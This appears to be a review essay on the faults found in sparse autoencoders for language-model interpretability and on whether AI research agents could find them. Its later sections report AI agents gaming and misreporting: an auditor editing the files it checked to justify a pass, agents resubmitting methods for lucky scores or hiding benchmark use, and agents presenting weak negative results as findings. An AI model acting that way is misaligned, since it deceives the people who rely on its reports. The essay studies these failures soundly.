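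The team trained its probes on about 4,000 prompts that used four jailbreaks, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. It also disguised harmless prompts as harmful ones, for example by asking the model to count the words in a harmful-looking text, which doesn't require following the text's instructions. The unfamiliar test set used different disguises, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

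The team expected sparse SAE probes to cope better with these changes. But an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

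The study's data cleaning worked against SAEs. Before the main experiments, the team used SAE latents to look for misleading cues in the data. One of the best latents for telling harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which separated the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. The team removed such differences, which helped the linear probe as much as the SAE probes. Without this cleaning, the linear probe might have learned the cues and done worse on unfamiliar data.

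Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. The SAEs may lack some of the relevant concepts or represent them badly. For example, feature absorption could cause a latent to miss cases it should detect. An SAE may also represent misleading cues as well as it represents the real ones, so training a sparse probe would not favor the right latents. The team suspected a mixture of these causes, so the explanation remains unsettled.

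The team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research for now and move to other topics, such as interpreting reasoning models. It said the probing results alone would not have justified this, and also cited the known flaws of SAEs and other teams' negative results on steering and on making models forget dangerous knowledge. It still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

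The study used one main task and a few thousand prompts. Its result depended less on scale than on choosing a difficult but measurable task and holding out some of the jailbreaks.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues, a separate group at Stanford, had released *AxBench* in January 2025. *AxBench* compared SAEs with other methods at detecting a concept in text and at steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include the concept. The comparison used two sizes of Gemma 2 and tested 500 concepts at each of four places in the models.

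A language model wrote the data for each concept. The tests included difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. A steered model therefore can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question.

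Prompting the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, some of the simplest methods did best. One of them, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones and uses the difference as the concept's direction. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive on either task.

AxBench took its concepts from automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. This should have helped the SAEs, because each concept already had a latent with a matching label. But if a label is wrong, a researcher who trusts it will steer with the wrong latent. Methods trained on examples of the concept don't have this problem, so AxBench tested the labels as well as the latents. Automation made a comparison of this size possible, since each generated example cost less than $0.00006. The most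 informative choice, though, was to include plain prompting among the methods compared.

### What a lost probing contest says about SAEs

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks made the strongest reply to DeepMind's study, in an exchange on X that he copied into the comments on the post. Marks argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which might be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

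A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post suggested why even a perfect SAE might lose to an ordinary probe. The model may not represent the relevant concept at layer 20, or may not represent it as a single direction at any layer. Some concepts may also consist of many smaller ones, too many for a sparse probe to include. An ordinary probe can avoid all of these problems by combining many weak clues. The reader suggested choosing the layer separately for each method. Someone replied that the fixed layer somewhat favoured ordinary probes, but doubted that it made a big difference.

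Smith and colleagues had partly conceded the point in their post, saying they were now much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data. But Marks's objection doesn't apply to one of their results, which doesn't depend on any theory about small sets of concepts. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents. On familiar test data, its AUROC was only 0.002 below that of a probe on the original activations, but on unfamiliar data it was 0.048 below. The reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent that the original activations contained.

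Marks also thought the strong baselines had wider implications than the DeepMind team had recognized. In his view, if an ordinary classifier does a job as well as an SAE, the job needed less interpretability than people believed, which lowers the value of interpretability in general. He thought a fairer test would have a person read the descriptions of the latents and exclude those that looked irrelevant, because these descriptions are the one thing SAE probes have that ordinary probes lack.

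Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a version of this with a language model as the reader. It ranked eight latents by relevance for each of three tasks, and the team kept only the top ones. On shifted data, this raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, but on the third the probe needed all eight latents. These gains were much smaller than the loss from the shift, so misleading latents were not the main problem there.

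### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tried to reconcile the negative results with continuing successes elsewhere. They argued that SAEs are weak at acting on known concepts but powerful for discovering unknown ones. In probing and steering, the researcher names the concept at the start, and many tools can then find it or add it. In discovery, the researcher is looking for the concept, for example by asking which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, or which concepts a language model represents while adding two numbers. An ordinary probe can't answer such questions because it needs examples labeled for a concept chosen in advance.

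The distinction fits the results published up to then, and Marks and the DeepMind team both saw some value in SAEs for generating hypotheses. But Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing which tasks SAEs had failed at, and one of their two main examples of success is Movva's own work. Claims about discovery also need to be tested against strong baselines. The misleading full stops were unknown until an SAE latent revealed them, but an ordinary probe then found them too. Marks mentioned an exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective, and searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs. A commenter who defended DeepMind's approach said it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than simpler methods.

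SAEs may also still be useful for some known concepts. The interpretability company Goodfire reports that SAE probes beat other methods at detecting personal data when trained on artificial text and tested on real text. It says they also did better with noisy labels and in languages other than English, and that the technology company Rakuten deployed them as a result. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage under these conditions. Both findings can be true, because an average over many datasets can include exceptions, but Goodfire is describing its own product on one task.

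In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) challenged AxBench by improving the SAE's side of the comparison. They replaced automatic descriptions with labels based on the tags people give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent that fires often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others gets the label "baseball". They then discarded latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best latent-label pairs, and chose a separate steering strength for each pair.

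SAE steering then performed almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights, but still worse than prompting. The result suggests that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen latents can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, while AxBench sampled its concepts, so the result doesn't show that an SAE will have a good latent for whatever concept a user wants. Their improvement also came from questioning a weak competitor, which this time was the SAE.

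## What scale, tools and human judgement contributed to each discovery

Bricken and colleagues recorded five of the six faults in some form in October 2023, all except probing. The histories of those five therefore begin with the same runs, tools and people, which makes them easier to compare. The table gives the date, evidence and essential drivers for each stage.

| Fault | First sighting | Recognition as a fault | Explanation | Confirmation |
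|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | October 2023, firing counts (tooling) | October 2023, density histogram and reading of latents (tooling, insight) | February 2024, shared encoder weights (insight) | Incomplete |
| Feature splitting | October 2023, dictionaries of several widths (scale, insight) | February 2024, argument from the loss (insight) | February 2024, the same argument (insight) | 2024–2025, toy data, then latents moved between SAEs (scale, tooling, insight) |
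| Splicing loss | October 2023, loss recovered (tooling) | February 2024, comparison with smaller models (insight) | 2024, linear and nonlinear error (scale, insight), incomplete | None yet |
| Feature absorption | October 2023, probable, gaps in the Arabic latent (tooling, insight) | September 2024, first-letter task (tooling, insight) | September 2024, argument from the loss (insight) | October 2024, toy data (insight) |
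| Scores on random networks | October 2023, shuffled transformer (tooling, insight) | January 2025, five sizes of model (insight) | October 2023, single-token latents (insight) | January 2025, noise control (insight) |
| Probing | Late 2024, more than 60 datasets (scale, tooling) | February 2025, 113 datasets and stronger baselines (scale, tooling, insight) | Unsettled | March 2025, unfamiliar jailbreaks (insight) |

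All six recognitions needed insight, partly by definition, because recognition means that a person treated something as a fault. Beyond insight, recognizing splitting, splicing loss and random networks required only published results, although Heap and colleagues ran new experiments anyway.

It is debatable when splicing loss was first recognized. In an appendix on choosing training settings, Bricken and colleagues wrote that the ablated model "may be an especially bad baseline" and that they considered the percentage an overestimate. They also mentioned unpublished experiments in which a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similarly high percentages. Anthropic's team had therefore made much the same comparison four months before a forum reader did. The table uses the later date because the team offered the comparison as a caveat about one number, while the reader used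 it to question how good the SAEs were.

### Who did what in the 2023 paper

The contribution statement in Bricken and colleagues' paper is the most direct evidence of how the team divided this work. It credits Adly Templeton with automatic plots comparing the experiments in a scan, a batch of runs with different settings. The other authors say it is hard to convey how much work Templeton and Trenton Bricken put into trying algorithms and settings. Brian Chen built the interface for browsing latents, and the published version covered 90 dictionaries. Batson analysed splitting with Jermyn and Olah and developed the sensitivity analysis, the kind of check that exposed the gaps in the Arabic latent.

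The statement credits different people with the sweeps and with the analysis of splitting, but some of the team both built tools and contributed ideas. Templeton built the plots and the software for switching latents off, made the shuffled transformer, and four months later helped explain why ultralow latents share a direction. Batson also worked on that explanation and had helped design metrics.

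The statement lists the shuffled transformer under "Analysis Infrastructure", while the table classifies it partly as insight because someone had to choose that control for the odd scores to appear. Either label is defensible. The statement doesn't record who first noticed the ultralow density cluster, the missed "al-" tokens or the high median score of the shuffled transformer, and there is no other direct evidence of who did.

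### The case for scale and tooling

The best argument for scale and tooling is that five of the faults were first seen in one paper, from a group with many runs and good software for inspecting them. If insight had been the main constraint, one might expect different groups to have found the faults. A researcher with only one dictionary could not have seen splitting.

Researchers also learned things from later runs that nobody had worked out by argument. The limits of Anthropic's April 2024 recipe for keeping latents alive showed up only in a very wide dictionary, and the part of the reconstruction error that doesn't shrink with width showed up only across a range of SAEs. A larger sweep also helped overturn the encouraging early results on probing.

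However, a simpler explanation for the concentration of sightings is that Bricken and colleagues published an unusually broad early study of SAEs on a language model, with long appendices. A study like that will include many of the oddities that are easy to see.

Splitting, absorption and random networks count against this reading more directly. In each case, the team already had the evidence and interpreted it in a reassuring way. More runs of the same kind would have repeated the results without changing how anyone interpreted them.

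### The case for human insight

Insight appears in 18 of the 21 table cells that name a driver, tooling in nine and scale in five. Insight's role is most persuasive where two people looked at the same results and only one saw a fault. Till used Anthropic's published examples of splitting to argue against Anthropic's interpretation. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in public SAEs after other researchers had noticed low recall in SAE latents and left it unexplained. Computing power was rarely the obstacle, since the toy models needed almost none and many other experiments used small public models.

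Dead latents are the clearest counterexample, because researchers found them mostly by counting how often each latent fired and plotting the counts in a histogram. Someone still had to examine the latents that rarely fired, but this was an obvious step once the histogram showed two peaks.

Insight also misled researchers. Nanda's second random seed and Gurnee's random noise were both sensible controls, but later work undermined the conclusions they supported. Other people were able to find the problems because the SAEs and plots were public. Till's reasoning about composite latents needed no experiment, but it showed only that they were possible and not how common they were. Testing it on GPT-2 took eight SAEs and a program that could move thousands of latents between them.

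### Whether the drivers are complements

A third reading is that scale, tools and human judgement work together, and each matters most at a different stage. Tools reveal an oddity, a person judges it a fault and explains it, and larger experiments show how far it extends. Absorption fits this reading well. A program measured recall over the whole vocabulary, someone asked why a latent for words starting with S missed "short", and tests on more than 200 SAEs showed that changing the width or sparsity would not solve the problem.

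A theory that gives scale, tools and human judgement each some role is hard to refute, so the test is whether its claim about stages holds. The case of random networks counts against that claim. Insight came first in that case, because the oddity appeared only after someone had chosen to shuffle the weights, and the main explanation came fifteen months before anyone treated the fault as serious. The work on probing doesn't divide neatly into stages either, because new runs alternated with fairer comparisons.

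A weaker version of the third reading still fits the six cases better than the other readings do. Most of the discoveries needed a tool that could show the anomaly and a person who doubted the convenient interpretation, but the two did not come in a fixed order. Scale was necessary less often, and it mattered most when the fault itself depended on width, as with feature splitting and the persistent part of the reconstruction error.

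### Fifteen months between an appendix and a paper

The time between first seeing an artifact and recognising it gives some idea of what researchers lacked. Bricken and colleagues recognised dead latents in the paper that first described them. Recognising splitting took about four months, absorption about eleven, and the high scores of random networks roughly fifteen, from October 2023 to January 2025.

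A lack of data can't explain most of that delay. Bricken and colleagues had published the shuffled transformer's latents and their scores for anyone to browse, and encouraged readers to look at them. Computing power was not scarce either, at least at the large companies. During those months, Anthropic and OpenAI went from training SAEs on small models to training them on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

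Better tools may account for part of it. Heap and colleagues describe the original scoring method as expensive. They used a cheaper one and open-source software from the research group EleutherAI, which had announced a pipeline of this kind in July 2024. Scoring latents from five sizes of model, each in several versions, would have been much harder for a university team without such software. Better tools do not explain the remaining six months or so, when the test was fairly easy to run.

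Another possible reason is that the same control had produced reassuring results elsewhere. According to Heap and colleagues, Adam Karvonen and others found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because text is already sparse in a way that matches meaning. The word "serendipitous" is rare, so an SAE can find it even in a network that has learned nothing. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, and no single symbol in the input stands for it.

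Model size also mattered. In the smallest Pythia model, random networks scored well above the noise control, but a noticeable gap still separated them from the trained network. The gap was narrower in the largest model. Someone who repeated the 2023 control only on a small model might have concluded that the scores worked.

Even so, lack of attention was probably a bigger obstacle than lack of data. Heap and colleagues left the random network's higher median score out of their review of earlier work. If researchers studying this exact question overlooked it, few others were likely to be aware of it. The reversal on probing was much faster. Kantamneni and Engels were re-examining their own results, and their supervisor suggested simple baselines, so they didn't need anyone to notice an appendix to someone else's paper.

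### SAEs trained with different seeds

Two findings from 2025 can test whether the pattern holds beyond the original six cases. If it does, each should involve an early measurement, a reassuring interpretation, and then a person who asks a more demanding question.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. An algorithm then matched the latents in one SAE one-to-one with those in the other to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

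Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained from different random seeds. Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 latents each, shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine seeds on Pythia 160M, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1.

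A hint of this appeared in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues compared A/1 with an SAE trained on their second transformer. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so the team emphasised how much the SAEs agreed. They suggested that poorly matched latents might come from different splits or from real differences between the transformers. The comparison could not separate these possibilities, because both the transformers and the SAEs had different seeds.

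*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which introduced end-to-end SAEs, compared two seeds and reported in an appendix that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose say that earlier work had found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds on GPT-2. Those SAEs were narrower and used an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that penalty than with TopK. The earlier results may well have been correct, but they did not carry over to wider dictionaries and newer designs.

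Width matters more here than in most of the six cases, because overlap falls as dictionaries grow. But the SAEs also had to start from different seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, so comparing any number of them could not reveal seed dependence, even though the collection had been very useful for studying absorption.

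*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) helped to explain the effect through a larger study, which compared SAEs trained with different seeds across several models, layers, widths and SAE types. Latents that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that did not reappear had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. Experiments with artificial data suggested that this instability can arise when several SAEs find the same small subspace (a set of directions and all their mixtures) but divide it along different axes. Their latents then fail to match one by one, although together they cover the same space. The study's scale made this explanation more general, but Paulo and Belrose had first asked whether individual latents would reappear.

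### Latents that miss similar text

Absorption is one reason a latent may fail to fire where it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such failures whatever their cause. They collected 15 passages on which a latent fired and had a language model write 10 new passages like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

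Among 1,347 latents with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9 in a Gemma Scope SAE with 1 million latents, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Average sensitivity also fell with width, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with 1 million. Even Matryoshka SAEs, which had reduced absorption, became less sensitive as their width increased.

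To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, human judges rated passages without knowing where they came from. They called 79% of the imitations on which the latent had not fired "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages on which it had. The imitations were therefore good enough, at least for latents that are easy to interpret. The study also left out rare latents and those that needed a long context, which removed 79% of the sample in the widest SAEs, so the 6% figure applies to fairly common and simple latents.

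Here too, an early observation did not immediately lead to a general test. In July 2024, two months before Chanin and colleagues named absorption, Nicholas Turner, Jermyn and Batson at Anthropic wrote that sensitivity had been harder to evaluate than specificity. They had Claude rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 short passages, then checked whether the corresponding latent fired. They tried four concepts, but one, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to yield enough passages. The latents did not perfectly fit the loose concepts the team had associated with them, and some evidence suggested that several latents together represented a broad topic.

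With that method, a miss could mean either that the latent had a gap or that its label was too broad. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the language model examples instead of a label. According to their contribution statement, Nathan Hu proposed the question and the approach, and Claire Tian implemented the method and ran the main study. Tools mattered more here than in the discovery of absorption, because the test needs a language model that can write convincing imitations. Unlike the first-letter task, the test doesn't need a complete list of correct answers.

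### What the published record leaves out

These comparisons include only published flaws. When an engineer spots a bug in a plot and fixes it the same afternoon, usually no one writes a paper about it. Most such cases would count as successes for tooling, so the record probably understates what routine monitoring achieves. The bug that marked every latent as dead during ghost-grad training is public only because Anthropic publishes informal notes. Failed hunches also leave few traces, which makes insight look more reliable than it is. The comparisons also omit flaws that no one has found, and finding some of them may require runs that only a few companies can afford.

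Hindsight also affects the dates, because a paper that reports hundreds of observations will contain a few that later seem prophetic. The missed "al-" tokens look like a first sighting because absorption now has a name. In the same paper, Bricken and colleagues note that the upper hump in A/16's density histogram may itself be two humps, at around one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000. They were still investigating the cause. If someone traces that division to a fault in SAE training, October 2023 will become the date of that fault's first sighting too, and the delay will look long.

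The six cases are also not fully independent. Five start from one paper, and a few people were involved in more than one case. Nanda supervised or contributed to several of the studies, and Bloom released the SAEs used in the splicing tests before he supervised the work on absorption. Researchers with different habits might have found other faults, or found these in another order.

Classifying the drivers also takes judgement. If the shuffled transformer counts only as tooling, in line with the contribution statement, insight appears in 17 cells instead of 18. If every human choice of what to measure counts as insight, it appears in all 21 and the comparison becomes useless. The boundary between insight and tooling also changes over time, because a good idea can become a routine check. Korznikov and colleagues needed insight to design SAEs with frozen random parts, but if a script later used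 those SAEs to expose a fault, that discovery would count as tooling.

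## Whether AI researchers could find such flaws

Once someone thinks of a check, software can repeat it on every new SAE. AI agents, which are language models that plan experiments, run code and read the results, might also think of new checks. Researchers disagree about whether agents would expose faults like these six sooner or help hide them.

### Two expectations

Optimists expect agents to make controls, baselines and labelled tasks so easy to run that researchers will use them routinely and notice a flawed SAE sooner. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *The Story is Not the Science*, where they propose that agents rerun the code behind interpretability research, which human reviewers often lack the time to do. Chenhao Tan, a member of the team, argues in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments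 to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. He thinks automation won't advance interpretability unless agents also do some of the reviewing. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that progress is likely because software may be able to verify interpretability results automatically. But it also says that simple automation may work only on problems with well-specified objectives, and that new paradigms would need AI systems capable of tasks lasting 40 to 1,000 hours.

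Sceptics expect AI agents to optimise the scores that the field already uses and inherit its blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-run alignment research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI might prolong reliance on flawed theories. They compare producing research faster to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

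Some builders of research agents share part of this worry. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) say in *The Agentic Scientist* that fully autonomous agents suffer from "myopic hill-climbing", making one small change after another to raise a score. An agent that worked this way on the usual SAE scores, sparsity and reconstruction, would have passed over Matryoshka SAEs, the design that did best on absorption.

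### Which steps an agent could take over

The table separates the questions people had to ask first from the checks a researcher could now describe to an agent in one sentence.

| Fault | Check an agent could run now | Question that came first |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Count firings and plot their densities | Do the rarely firing latents mean anything? |
| Feature splitting | Move latents between SAEs of different widths | Could the loss reward combinations of features? |
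| Splicing loss | Compare the spliced model with smaller models, on short and long passages | How bad is this loss for a working model? |
| Feature absorption | Run the first-letter metric | Is there one latent per letter? |
| Scores on random networks | Shuffle the weights and score the latents again | Would a network that has learned nothing score as well? |
| Probing | Tune the baselines and choose between probes on validation data | What else could explain the SAE's lead? |

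Some of the questions in the last column are general enough that a researcher could give them to an agent as standing instructions, such as to ask what else might explain each result or to build the strongest competing method it can. The question about letters is harder to turn into a rule, because Chanin and colleagues had to choose a task for which a program could list every correct answer, and then treat the absence of the set of 26 latents as worth investigating.

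An agent also has to interpret its checks correctly. In 2023, the result from the shuffled transformer was a clear warning, but the researchers who had thought of the control treated it as a quirk. An agent that runs a hundred controls could make the same mistake with any of them.

### Agents as auditors

The best evidence that AI researchers could find such flaws comes from audits of finished research. Bai and colleagues built an agent called MechEvalAgent and tested it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by agents and 10 by people. MechEvalAgent reruns a project's code, tries to reproduce the results, tests whether the findings hold for new models or data, and fills in a yes-or-no checklist. Human experts used the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and another 51 that the experts had missed.

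In one project, an agent had reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 and flagged the difference. Bai and colleagues traced it to the agent's code, which had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to audit an agent's project and about an hour to audit a human one, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours. The full system's judgments matched the experts' more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run code.

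The study has some weaknesses. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them assessed each project. In early runs, the auditor sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, although it had been told not to.

A project can pass such an audit while relying on a bad measure. If an auditor had rerun the shuffled transformer in 2023, it would have got the same scores and probably approved the result. It would have been more likely to find the fault in the GPT-2 SAEs that failed on passages longer than 128 tokens, because testing them on different text could have exposed it.

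Newer audit systems also depend on what researchers record. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), auditing agents were more accurate with that system's detailed records than with those of two other research agents. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes agents that run the code behind conference papers and decide whether the authors need to explain or repair something. Checklists that the authors filled in helped the agents decide what to run within a limited budget. This works well for problems that authors know how to declare, but nobody could have declared absorption before someone noticed it.

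Records matter even more when an AI system did the original research. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) studied four pitfalls of such systems, including metric misuse (reporting whichever metrics look best) and post-hoc selection (testing many methods and reporting only the winners). A language model given only a system's paper detected metric misuse with 49% accuracy and post-hoc selection with 53.5%, about the same as guessing. When it was also given the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 73.5% and 70%.

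### Finding a latent for a given concept

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested agents on SAEs directly. Each of their 20 tasks named a concept, such as Portuguese text or reports of clinical symptoms. The agent had to find the latent that best represented it among the 131,072 in a Gemma Scope SAE. It could write its own test sentences and see which latents fired on them. The researchers then scored its choice on three measures:

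- how strongly the latent fired on the concept compared with other latents
- how well it separated the concept from similar or unrelated text
- how well it steered the model towards the concept

The best of ten agents scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for latents that experts chose. The best agent score for separating the concept from other text was 92.9, compared with 98.9 for the experts' latents. The gap was much wider for steering, where the scores were 31.5 and 57.8.

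Some of the overall gap comes from the scoring. On the Portuguese task, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol chose a latent that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' choice. The agent's latent scored only 64 points, against 95 for the experts' latent, because it fired weakly compared with other latents.

The agents could design good controls. While looking for a latent for cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that fired at a strength of 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and the candidate fired at 44.0 and 24.5. Claude concluded that the latent was detecting the letters "cat" and rejected it.

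Interpreting the results was harder. On the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but submitted a latent that had fired more strongly on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). Another model, GLM-5.2, was looking for a latent for clinical symptoms and chose one that fired at 70.3 on a medical history with no symptoms. In its report, the model dismissed this as negligible.

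Three agents submitted Portuguese latents that did not fire on an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain, a gap their own test sentences had not exposed. Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption by investigating a similar gap, but *SAEScientist-Bench* scores agents on finding a better latent, not on explaining why one fails to fire. It also gives agents the concept, so it can't test whether they would think to look for 26 spelling latents.

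### Raising a score that someone else chose

Agents do better when people have already defined the failure and a way to measure it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known problems in small language models, including sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them on three to five benchmarks. The top method for every problem also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

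The researchers designed the score to make shortcuts difficult. For each benchmark, they measured what fraction of the gap a method closed between the original model and a perfect result, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. When agents optimised only one benchmark, their gains did not generalise.

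Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Among 150 equally good methods whose scores differed only by random noise, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

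Monitoring detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs, and the team excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others tried to hide that they had used benchmark data.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a smaller experiment that applied the same approach to SAEs. A researcher who helped create *SynthSAEBench* asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on that benchmark's artificial data. The F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching a supervised probe. Claude adapted one improvement from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning that the researcher had never heard of.

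The new encoder estimates which latents should fire, then corrects the estimate using what the reconstruction missed. One correction worked best. With more than three, the SAE seemed to explain more of the variation in the activations while tracking the true features less well. Claude could avoid adding too many because the benchmark's true features are known. On a real language model, an agent trying to maximise explained variance would have had a reason to keep adding corrections.

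The researcher has not shown that the gains carry over to language models, and the new encoder seemed to break on them at its original setting. Claude was also overconfident. It maintained that one idea had failed, although a bug had prevented the experiment from testing anything, until the researcher told it to check whether the code was running.

In the comments, Bussmann reported that his own Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same task with a different method. Another commenter suspected that many such gains are noise, since agents can try far more ideas than people can. The researcher agreed that the experiment probably contained a lot of noise, but thought the approach was worthwhile even if only one result in ten was useful.

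### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions to answer rather than a score to raise. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers behind the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

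The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, but ruled them out using small datasets that they selected by hand or generated, and presented these weak negative results as real findings.

Such errors would be serious in a search for SAE faults. Suppose a latent should fire on a certain set of words but misses 5% of them. A test on 20 words drawn at random from that set has a 36% chance of including none of the missed ones, so an agent could easily conclude that the latent has no fault.

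AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the two agents mostly added caveats and kept their designs. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Human researchers can also respond to a problem with a caveat, as Bricken and colleagues did with their zero-ablation baseline.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were judging. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. So the problems were not specific to one model, though a newer one might do better.

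### Tests of falsification

In early 2025, language models were unreliable at showing that something was wrong, even when they were told it was. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gave them incorrect programs from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked for an input that would make each program fail. The models often couldn't find one, even when they were also given a correct program for comparison.

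*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes POPPER, a system that divides the work of testing a hypothesis against a dataset between several agents. One agent designs a test that could count against the hypothesis, another discards the test if it isn't relevant enough, and a third runs it if it is kept. The system can repeat this up to a set limit and combines the results under a preset error threshold. Without the relevance check, an agent could run many tests that have little bearing on the hypothesis.

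More recent work shows that language models can find counterexamples to precise claims. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a small open model had to break a rule that a vehicle's speed stays at or below 120 for 20 seconds. It succeeded on its first attempt by choosing full throttle and no brake. That example is easy, but the paper reports that language models frequently broke the rules they were given. The tasks differ from those of 2025, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much models have improved.

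*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a similar method on SAEs. When a latent seems to detect reasoning, a language model writes text that contains no reasoning but might still make the latent fire. It also paraphrases reasoning that made the latent fire, to test whether the latent stops firing. Bricken and colleagues tested their Arabic latent for the same two kinds of error, but they needed a complete set of labels. A language model can now produce test cases for concepts without such labels.

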